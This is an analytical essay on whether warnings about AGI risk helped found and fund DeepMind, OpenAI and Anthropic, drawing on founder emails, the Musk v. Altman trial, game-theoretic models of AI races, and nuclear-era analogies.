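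Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind comes closer to the feared mechanism, in which a warning about AI leads someone to fund it. As the story is usually told, Musk explained to Hassabis that a colony on Mars would give humanity a refuge if something went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that a rogue AI could follow him there. Musk responded by investing in DeepMind, apparently so that he could keep an eye on the technology.

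Musk's investment may have mattered more for drawing Google's attention to DeepMind than for the money. Musk boasted of it to Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and the LessWrong reviewer thinks this possibly helped to prompt Google to buy DeepMind in 2014. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself and lost. Facebook had also bid, and offered more than Google, but Hassabis thought Mark Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. With two of the world's richest companies bidding for it, DeepMind no longer depended on people who worried about AI risk.

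### Altman's email to Musk

Musk and Altman, two of OpenAI's founders, had taken in the warning about AI's danger as well as the claim about its power, unlike Karnofsky's imaginary friend. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that machines much cleverer than people could escape human control. Musk recommended the book on Twitter that summer and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman praised it on his blog, where he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

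*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a LessWrong compilation, includes an email that Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and suggested that someone other than Google should build it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he then ran, should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field, and he proposed that a nonprofit should hold the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

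The rest of Altman's email depends on its claim that nobody can stop AI, but he gave no argument for that claim. A month later he described the laboratory's mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for individual empowerment, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He was also preparing a letter about regulating AI, and advised holding it back until the laboratory was under way. Musk agreed with all of this.

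Musk's worry also led him to fund OpenAI. In November 2015 he told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that the $100 million they planned to announce would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. He ended up giving much less, about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017 according to Ortutay (2026) in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, though this still made him OpenAI's main funder.

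But much of the founders' fear was that someone else would control AGI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if a company with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. In September 2017 the co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Their email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, agreed with him that Hassabis might create one, but objected that the company structure Musk wanted would let Musk do the same. A dictator needs an AGI that obeys, so this fear is different from the fear that nobody will be able to control it. The remedy can also be different, since a founder who fears that the wrong person will win can try to win himself.

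OpenAI's founders also heard new objections within weeks of the launch. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name the court redacted wrote to Musk that openly sharing AI might increase the danger, and pointed him to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. The essay argued that if unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI, publishing everything helps whichever unscrupulous person has the most hardware. Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, for recruitment. Musk answered only "Yup". They understood the argument, and it changed their plans for publishing but did not make them reconsider whether to build AI.

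### What the founders told the court

In the spring of 2026, Musk and Altman testified about OpenAI's origins after Musk sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" Musk said, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that it would be fine as long as the AI survived. Musk said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and settled on an open-source nonprofit. He also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

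Altman put less weight on extinction. He testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (Fortune, 2026). He also said he almost didn't start it because Google seemed so far ahead (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

Musk and Altman each gave an account that suited him. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes the case as a fight over which of them could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. Musk recalled that OpenAI had a charitable purpose, which his suit depended on. Altman recalled a principle that no one person should have control, which supported his claim that Musk had wanted it. Mallaby's explanation for Musk's part is less flattering. He says Musk remained bitter after DeepMind turned down his bid, and wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't.

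The 2015 emails are better evidence because neither man was writing for a jury. But Altman wanted Musk's money and public support, and he knew that Musk was afraid of AI, so he had good reason to open by wondering whether anyone could stop it. Two years later, Sutskever and Brockman, who worked with Altman daily, told him that they didn't understand his "cost function" and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Whether or not Altman was sincere, fear of AI helped to pay for OpenAI, because it helped persuade Musk to fund it. If Altman meant what he wrote, it had motivated one of the founders too.

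### Altman's compliment to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He gave three reasons: Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

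The tweet is probably the most quoted evidence that warnings about AGI backfired. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeats the part about OpenAI as a measure of Yudkowsky's influence. Altman had reasons to write it whether or not it was true. Yudkowsky had publicly blamed people like him for humanity's coming destruction, and Smoking Robot interprets the tweet as Altman retaliating. Telling a critic that he did more than anyone to cause what he fears is an effective taunt, and it also lets Altman share responsibility for the AI race with Yudkowsky, who wants it stopped.

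Altman was right in his tweet about DeepMind's funding, since other accounts confirm the introduction to Thiel, and he would know what interested him and his friends. His claim about the decision to start OpenAI is harder to support. In the 2015 emails in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, he and Musk discuss Google, governance, pay and recruitment, and neither mentions Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky may have mattered indirectly, because Bostrom's book drew on his ideas and he had helped create the circles where both founders heard about the danger. That makes him one of several distant causes, but the inventors of modern neural networks have a much better claim to having done the most to accelerate AGI.

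Yudkowsky doesn't appear to have answered the tweet directly, but he had already written that OpenAI's launch did so much harm that nothing else the people involved had done mattered by comparison. If Altman was right about Yudkowsky's role, that judgement applies to Yudkowsky as well. In Roose's profile, he described OpenAI's management as "noticeably worse than the pack". When Roose asked whether his followers might turn violent, Yudkowsky replied that refusing to discuss a threat to all life, because somebody might twist the words and do something stupid, "would be a foolish way for humanity to go extinct". He would presumably say the same about the risk that somebody hears the warning and founds an AI company.

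### Whether warnings recruited researchers

A laboratory also needs people to do the work. *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a forum post from 2023, takes its title from a parasite that passes back and forth between cats and rodents, by way of a well-known essay about ideas that thrive on opposition. It offers seven pieces of evidence that talk of doom and progress in AI feed each other:

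1. Altman's tweet about Yudkowsky.
2. Engineers who hear about doom might decide that building AI is fascinating, a race or inevitable, and join in.
3. Funders and executives might see an opportunity for similar reasons.
4. Progress in AI makes doom a more relevant topic.
5. People who worry about doom encourage each other to follow and discuss every advance.
6. The two causes rise in status together, since Yudkowsky got a *Time* article and a TED talk only after AI had made big advances.
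7. Ideas spread through conflict, and each side gives the other an opponent.

Only the tweet describes anybody who built AI because of a warning. The items about engineers and funders describe what such people might do. Those about relevance and status mostly concern the effect of AI progress on warnings, which is plausible but doesn't show that warnings sped anything up. The post expresses some doubt that its evidence is enough. One commenter vaguely remembers that early LessWrong influenced Legg, but LessWrong opened in 2009, six years after he started his PhD. Another asks for the actual evidence and comes up with only the three obvious cases: OpenAI, Anthropic and a later venture of Musk's.

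Roose provides some evidence from individual researchers, writing that he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* inspired their choice of career. Yudkowsky wrote this fan fiction to teach readers to reason better. It introduced many young people to his worldview, and some of them went on to work at OpenAI and Google. But the novel is hardly a warning about AGI, and a reader who liked clever heroes and computers might well have ended up in technology anyway. Roose also doesn't say how many of these employees work on safety.

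DeepMind used warnings in its hiring. Legg told TIME that he would talk to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how they reacted. He said many people found the subject "completely bonkers", and he wanted colleagues who could think beyond the technology of the day. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, says her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future, but she took the job. Hearing the warning from a future colleague may have reassured applicants like her, since it suggested that the company took the danger seriously.

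OpenAI's early pay offers give a rough idea of what its mission was worth to recruits. In a February 2016 email, Brockman listed what they could earn elsewhere. Facebook had made one researcher a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year and was paying another researcher $800,000, mostly in stock. OpenAI's founding team had accepted offers of $175,000, which rose to $275,000 the day after the launch, plus a stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. Even allowing for the stake, some of them gave up a lot of money. Altman wrote that everyone was motivated by the mission, and that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

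The mission that OpenAI's recruits signed up for differed somewhat from the warning, though. OpenAI's announcement promised to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity and to keep it out of the hands of a few, and the drafts that Musk and Altman exchanged don't mention extinction. Musk thought the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. People may have joined for the chance to do ambitious research for everyone's benefit, with interesting colleagues and no commercial pressure. Most of the people OpenAI wanted were also already in the field. Sutskever came from Google, and Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after he recruited Sutskever. Moving a researcher from one laboratory to another doesn't increase the number of researchers, but it may create a rival laboratory. Musk wanted his staff to work with "a high sense of urgency" because he expected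 to "get whipped by Deepmind" otherwise.

Anthropic fits the same pattern. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) describes it as the creation of seven former OpenAI leaders. They left over disagreements about the company's direction, including how seriously it took safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021 to study the safety of powerful AI by building it. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had long donated to work on AI risk, led its first funding round of $124 million. Of the three laboratories, Anthropic has the clearest link to warnings, through both its founders and its funding. But concern about danger didn't bring its founders into capabilities work, because they were already building some of the most powerful AI systems in the world. The immediate result of their leaving was that OpenAI had a new competitor.

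People also build AI with no encouragement from the AI-risk community. Geoffrey Hinton had been working on neural networks for decades before anyone worried that talk of AI's power might tempt researchers. He once told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

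### What would have happened anyway

Even if nobody had ever warned about AGI, a neural network built by Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky would still have won the 2012 ImageNet contest in recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. Google had already started a deep-learning team, Google Brain, and the result led companies to compete for researchers. At the end of that year, Thiel judged AI too mainstream. If he had never met Hassabis, DeepMind might have started smaller or later, but within about two years money for this kind of research had become much easier to find.

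Facebook shows what a large company would do without the warnings. Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" and thought disaster from AI far-fetched, yet his company bid for DeepMind and offered researchers huge salaries. In emails that OpenAI (2024) released during its dispute with Musk, Sutskever estimated that by July 2017 Facebook's AI laboratory had between 15,000 and 20,000 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, and Google Brain had around 100,000. OpenAI had 600. Sutskever was asking for a bigger budget, so he had a reason to stress the gap, but it was enormous on any estimate. He also argued that neural networks had always been the right idea and had only needed modern hardware. If so, faster chips would have driven progress regardless of who was worried about AI.

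This argument is weaker than it appears. Google had more than 150 times as many processors as OpenAI and still didn't release the chatbot that changed the industry. The LessWrong review says that DeepMind underestimated how much AI would improve from making models bigger, and fell behind for a while around 2019. Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force, while OpenAI respected engineers and was willing to bet on size. If OpenAI hadn't existed, somebody else would surely have tried this eventually, but Google was slow to see its value despite having the most hardware.

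OpenAI also changed how companies released AI. According to the same review, companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out in response to a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. "Once ChatGPT had been embraced by consumers, the incentives for gradualism crumbled," Mallaby writes. Five months later, Hassabis told him that it was wartime and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. All three laboratories had roots in fears about AI, yet OpenAI hurried because of a rumour about Anthropic, and DeepMind felt obliged to respond. But Anthropic had built such a product, which suggests that the technology was ready and the public would have seen something like ChatGPT fairly soon.

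Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer isn't convinced, and reads Mallaby's own evidence as showing that Altman and Musk started one for reasons unrelated to China. Commenters on the *Toxoplasma* post are also divided. One agrees that Yudkowsky may have been important to OpenAI but doubts that OpenAI was pivotal to progress in AI. Another says that no one can blame Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity for Hiroshima without considering how else history might have gone. That point is fair, because Yudkowsky could have played a part in events that would have happened without him.

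### How much acceleration the record supports

Two quantities matter for each laboratory. Let *p* be the chance that it would not have existed in anything like its actual form without the warnings, and *t* the time by which the laboratory brought AI progress forward. The expected counterfactual acceleration is then

$$A = p \cdot t$$

Nobody has measured either number, so any values are guesses, though the record supports some more than others. For DeepMind, *p* should be low, because Legg and Hassabis wanted to build AGI for their own reasons and Thiel invested in a contrarian bet. If *p* is 0.2 and DeepMind brought progress forward by a year, the warnings account for about two and a half months. Somebody who blames the AI-risk community for the introduction to Thiel, as well as for its warnings, might double or triple *p*. Blaming it for the introduction is reasonable, but that complaint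 is about whom Yudkowsky helped, and keeping quiet about the danger wouldn't have addressed it.

The value of *p* should be higher for OpenAI, perhaps 0.6. Musk expressed his fear of AI before OpenAI was founded, in the founding emails, and in his testimony. Without his money and name, Altman would have struggled to recruit against Google, and Altman has said that he nearly didn't try. If OpenAI brought forward large language models and the public race by one to two years, the warnings account for seven to fourteen months of that. If Google or Facebook would have got there within six months anyway, the figure falls to less than four months. The estimates for DeepMind and OpenAI also can't simply be added together, because Musk might never have backed OpenAI if Google hadn't bought DeepMind.

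The case is therefore strongest for funders, especially Musk. He heard that AI might destroy humanity, invested in DeepMind, failed to buy it and then funded its rival, OpenAI. In 2023 he founded another AI company, xAI. The case is next strongest for founders. Altman had read the warnings and used them to justify building AGI, although he may have wanted to build it anyway. For researchers, there is good evidence that concern about AI influenced where some of them worked, but much less that it brought many people into capabilities work who would otherwise have done something else. Finding out would require asking a large sample of them what they were planning to do before they heard the warnings, and whether they believed them.

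## How belief in a decisive prize turns into a race

The most hazardous claim in a warning about AGI is that whoever builds it first will win a decisive prize, a lasting advantage over everyone else. Someone who believes only that AGI would be powerful can let others take the risks and buy the product later, but someone who believes in the prize can't risk waiting. He also has a reason to skimp on safety, because a careful AGI that comes second is worth little to him. Once he speeds up, his rivals have more reason to do the same.

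People who understand the danger may still race. In August 2026, Elon Musk warned employees of the coding-tool company Cursor that AI was uncontrollable, while urging SpaceX, which now owns his AI company, to catch up with its rivals, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Tortured AI Logic Stuns Critics* (2026).

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up in such a race if they knew exactly what they were risking. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with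 probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own level of safety, regardless of the precautions other teams took.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. A team that believes in a decisive prize has a high *e*.

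Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's capability, and that the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing safety below *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth at most about *s* − *D* to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore stays where it is as long as

$$s - D \le s(1-e), \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{D}{e}$$

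The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the runner-up, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it chooses 0.2, and its AI causes a disaster 80% of the time. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the same lead is enough for complete safety.

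Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. If no team knows even its own capability, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Trimming safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. But trimming also makes its AI riskier by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases it would have won anyway. The expected gain and the added risk balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), with *s* capped at 1. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weaker teams take bigger risks.

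Setting *μ* to 1 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous throughout the table, except when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, meaning that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, a reckless team can win only if every team happens to be weak, which becomes less likely as teams join. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger.

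Surprisingly, information can do harm. Ignorance is the safest state in every row, which Armstrong and colleagues call a special case of an information hazard. But this information is about how capable the teams are, not how dangerous AI is, so the model isn't a direct argument against warnings.

### What a warning adds when everyone knows the danger

Each team in the model knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster and chooses that likelihood deliberately, so telling the teams that AI is dangerous changes nothing. A public warning does harm if it brings in another team or increases enmity. Musk has blamed himself for something like bringing in another team. In July 2026 he said that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had sped up the race he hoped to slow (*Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, The News International, 2026).

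The effect on enmity is less obvious, because *e* depends on how a team ranks three outcomes: winning, losing to a rival and disaster. It is the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster, each compared with winning:

$$e = \frac{\text{value of winning} - \text{value of a rival's success}}{\text{value of winning} - \text{value of a disaster}}$$

A government might value winning at 100, a rival's success at 60 and a disaster at 0, which makes its enmity 0.4. An adviser then persuades it that AGI is a decisive prize. It now values winning at 1,000 and a rival's success at 0, because it expects a victorious rival to dominate it, and its enmity rises to 1. Someone then convinces it that a disaster would kill everyone, which it values at −4,000, and its enmity falls to 1,000/5,000, or 0.2. If its rival's values change in the same way, a leader with a lead of 0.2 would choose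 safety of 0.5 at first, 0.2 once both governments saw AGI as a decisive prize, and 1 once both also understood how bad a disaster would be.

These values are invented, but the direction of each change follows from the definition. The claim about the prize raises enmity, while a vivid account of the disaster lowers it. A warning does harm here if listeners believe the claim about the prize but regard the disaster as an ordinary setback, or if they hate their rivals so much that extinction seems hardly worse than defeat. Musk's "extreme mental stress" at the thought of DeepMind winning suggests that enmity can be high even among people who take extinction seriously.

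The model also leaves out the simplest benefit of warnings. Real developers may be wrong about how safe their AI is, and an accurate warning could lead them to take more care. Also, nobody in the model can decide not to build AI.

Newer models add the option to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms push a shared frontier forward, and when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't reliably see whether the others have stopped, the result is a war of attrition. A warning can therefore make every firm want to stop without getting any of them to do so. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about governments. Each can pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a separate variable, from 0 to 1, measures how much the winner gains over the loser. Because that variable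 is separate, losing the race doesn't have to be treated as equivalent to an uncontrolled superintelligence. The paper argues that self-interest could then lead countries to a moratorium.

### When knowing about a rival makes the race safer

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption and found that information about rivals often reduces the risk. In their model of two states, *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and state 1 wins with probability

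$$P = \frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1) + \exp(mk_2)}$$

The number *m* measures decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. The size of the prize is a separate matter, covered by enmity. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time, and as *m* grows without limit the model approaches Armstrong's.

When two states learn each other's capabilities, both can relax if the gap between them is large, but both cut corners if it is small. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners adds little to the chance of winning, so the reassuring effect is stronger. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, states that know each other's capabilities run a lower risk than states that know only their own, until *m* reaches about 6. Above that, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues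 had found for bitter rivals.

Nobody knows the value of *m* for AGI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it tends to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when the next system builds on the last one. By that standard, talk about AGI was less risky early on than it was after companies had found that bigger models worked better. They also find that states take less care if the loser's AI can cause a disaster too, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This probably describes AGI better than a model in which only the winner's AI is dangerous.

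Hostility also affects what the weaker side does with a risky technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds off on the technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the same research, a bigger gap between leader and laggard makes the race safer if hostility is low and more dangerous if it is high. In Fernández Domingos and Han's online game, players who fell behind tended to take more risks.

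*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) focuses on the act of warning, which none of the models above includes. In it, a laboratory finds proof that its AI has a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish that proof. Publishing helps defenders, for example by letting them patch vulnerable software. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a rival that reads the warning will suspect that it is falling behind.

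In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories with such proof are advanced, and the rival will speed up if it thinks the chance that a publishing laboratory is advanced is above 60%. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so only 18% of them publish, compared with 28% of the others. As a result, exactly 60% of the laboratories that publish are advanced. The rival is then indifferent, and speeds up after 61% of warnings. The warnings still make an accident slightly less likely overall, because the defenders' response cuts the chance by three percentage points and the rival adds four only when it speeds up. Warning is therefore worthwhile unless the rival speeds up more than 75% of the time.

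Ding also proves more generally that voluntary warnings reduce the risk on average, even though they provoke rivals, if a laboratory's only gain from warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. This is because a laboratory that expected the provocation to outweigh the benefit would stay silent. The result no longer holds if somebody rewards the laboratory for speaking, with money or publicity. In the example, when the reward is large enough, the rival always speeds up and accidents become more likely.

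### A warning that started a programme

Physicists warned the US government about a decisive prize, the atomic bomb, and it responded by building one. On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Leo Szilard had largely written. It said that a chain reaction in uranium might soon lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that a single one, carried by boat, could destroy a whole port. It also said that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Szilard had conceived of the chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet for years, but now he wanted the government to find money for the physicists and secure a supply of ore.

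The letter's immediate effect was small. Roosevelt appointed a committee, whose first grant was $6,000. He did not approve a serious programme until 9 October 1941, after British scientists had reported that a bomb was feasible. The letter was one of several causes, and Britain might well have alerted him without it. Still, the programme that became the Manhattan Project began with a warning, and at its peak it absorbed 0.4% of American GDP in a year.

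The letter to Roosevelt is a different kind of attention hazard from Karnofsky's story about the friend who hears only half the message, because Roosevelt understood all of it. Szilard feared that a particular enemy would get the weapon, and he deliberately asked for speed. The letter is more like Altman's 2015 proposal that someone other than Google should build AI first than a plea to leave AGI alone.

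Belfield (2022) argues in *Are you really in a race?* that the physicists were racing against nobody. Hitler decided against an atomic programme in June 1942. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Belfield adds that Werner Heisenberg, the chief scientist, couldn't guarantee that a nuclear reaction wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

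American physicists had the same fear. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Edward Teller privately urged delay to allow more calculations, and some of his colleagues remained uneasy until after the first test, even though the calculations had shown that the catastrophe was very unlikely. The comparison is imperfect because the Germans' reasons were mainly practical, but it suggests that a warning of universal ruin has less effect on people who think an enemy is about to overtake them.

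A race can evidently continue after the belief that started it is gone. In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Einstein as saying that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". (Emery-Xu and colleagues say he wrote this to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt had died two years earlier.) By late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat had learned that there was no German bomb to deter, and he left the project. Belfield says he was the only scientist who did. Officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from explaining why, in case others followed him.

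### The missile gap and other imaginary races

The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force and CIA expected several hundred Soviet intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, Daniel Ellsberg and his colleagues worked frantically to close the supposed gap. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate counted four Soviet intercontinental missiles, when the United States had about 40.

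Emery-Xu and colleagues think Khrushchev hoped that the Americans would give up if they believed they were far behind. But he offered no proof of a Soviet lead, and fear of being behind made the Americans build faster. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand missiles. Khrushchev's bluff resembles an attention hazard, but it is unusual because the message that set off the race was false and he expected it to have the opposite effect.

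Belfield guesses that the fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and that the missile gap brought the build-up of intercontinental missiles forward by around five years. Both figures are rough because they depend on what the United States would have done otherwise. The decade estimate assumes that no government would have made a comparable effort in the early Cold War, which seems doubtful if Stalin or Truman would have wanted the bomb anyway. Belfield also cites an earlier "bomber gap", and a Soviet biological-weapons programme that grew partly because Soviet leaders wrongly thought the Americans were cheating on the treaty that banned such weapons.

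One reader of the essay pointed out that judgment is easy in hindsight, and that under real uncertainty one must weigh the chance of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb. Belfield agreed that the physicists' decision was defensible in 1939. Another reader objected that Belfield had chosen two cases that suited him and said little about cases where countries underestimated their rivals. American officials, for instance, expected the Soviet Union to take ten years to build a bomb, and it took four. Belfield conceded that he hadn't shown which error is more common and said he had meant to offer a cautionary tale. An article on the same theme in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) accepts that some sprints for new weapons are justified, and recommends gathering as much intelligence as possible about what rivals are doing.

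Belfield feared that well-meaning people working on AGI safety would become convinced that an unsafe opponent, most likely China, had a fair chance of building AGI first. They would then campaign for an American sprint, and perhaps discover too late that China hadn't been sprinting.

### From race talk to race policy

Politicians were talking about a decisive prize in AI well before that. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Two months earlier, China's government had published a plan to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. There is little reason to think Yudkowsky or Bostrom prompted either the remark or the plan. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, had shown what AI could do.

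In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of a race, and of somebody winning it, from the dangers of talking about one. They argued that even if no race exists, the rhetoric can make governments insecure, discourage cooperation on safety and eventually start the race it describes. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project for the common good. In Armstrong's terms, race talk raises enmity even if the speaker has no evidence about the rival's capability.

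The warning closest to what Belfield feared was Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked on the OpenAI team for controlling future superintelligent systems. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that superintelligence would follow and give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He expected the American government to eventually take over the work. He also took the technical danger seriously, and argued that a comfortable American lead would leave time to deal with it.

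*Racing to the Precipice* partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a leader with a larger *D* can take more safety precautions. But his essay could also affect the other quantities. Suppose it doubles the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4, but also convinces both governments that coming second would be as bad as a disaster, which raises enmity from 0.5 to 1. Safety stays at 0.4, because the higher enmity cancels out the benefit of the larger lead. If China then responds with its own programme and cuts the lead back to 0.2, safety falls to 0.2. The argument for a lead works best if the rival doesn't hear it, but Aschenbrenner's essay is on the internet.

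The essay reached political circles. Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media that September. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and priority access to the supplies they needed. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Garrison Lovely replied the next day, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, that the commission had given little evidence of this.

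The dates alone don't show that Aschenbrenner influenced the commission. The commission's job is to assess risks from China, and ChatGPT had made AI an obvious concern. If warnings had an effect, they probably gave the commission the idea that AGI in particular was the thing to race for.

The new administration adopted the language of competition in 2025. In Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The White House called its July AI strategy *Winning the Race*. In November, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, and in it he compared the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

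*How to make the best of the most important century?* called this the competition frame, but most of the argument was about industry, exports and military strength, and little of it was about a machine that might escape control. The July strategy also directed officials to test advanced models for national-security risks and to fund research into how AI systems work and how to control them. So officials who wanted to win the race had also accepted part of the case for caution.

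Beijing took a different position in public: three days after the White House published its strategy, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. The "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet issued in August 2025 set targets for using AI across the economy and didn't announce a sprint to AGI. These public positions are weak evidence about what the government was doing in private. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies openly aimed at AGI, so there was certainly a commercial race. But these plans showed no sign of a state-led Chinese Manhattan Project, which would have justified an American one.

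### What the jury heard from Stuart Russell

The trial between Musk and OpenAI showed how hard it is to explain the danger of a race without stating the prize. Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, as their only expert on AI. On 30 April 2026, before he appeared, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he couldn't discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

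On 4 May Russell told the jurors about cybersecurity threats, misaligned AI and winner-take-all pressure around AGI. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he described a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety". The ruling allowed a safety expert to describe the prize but not the worst of the danger. The jurors were deciding a dispute about a charity and were unlikely to found AI companies, so the ruling probably did no harm. A minister who heard the same testimony could easily conclude that his country needed to win.

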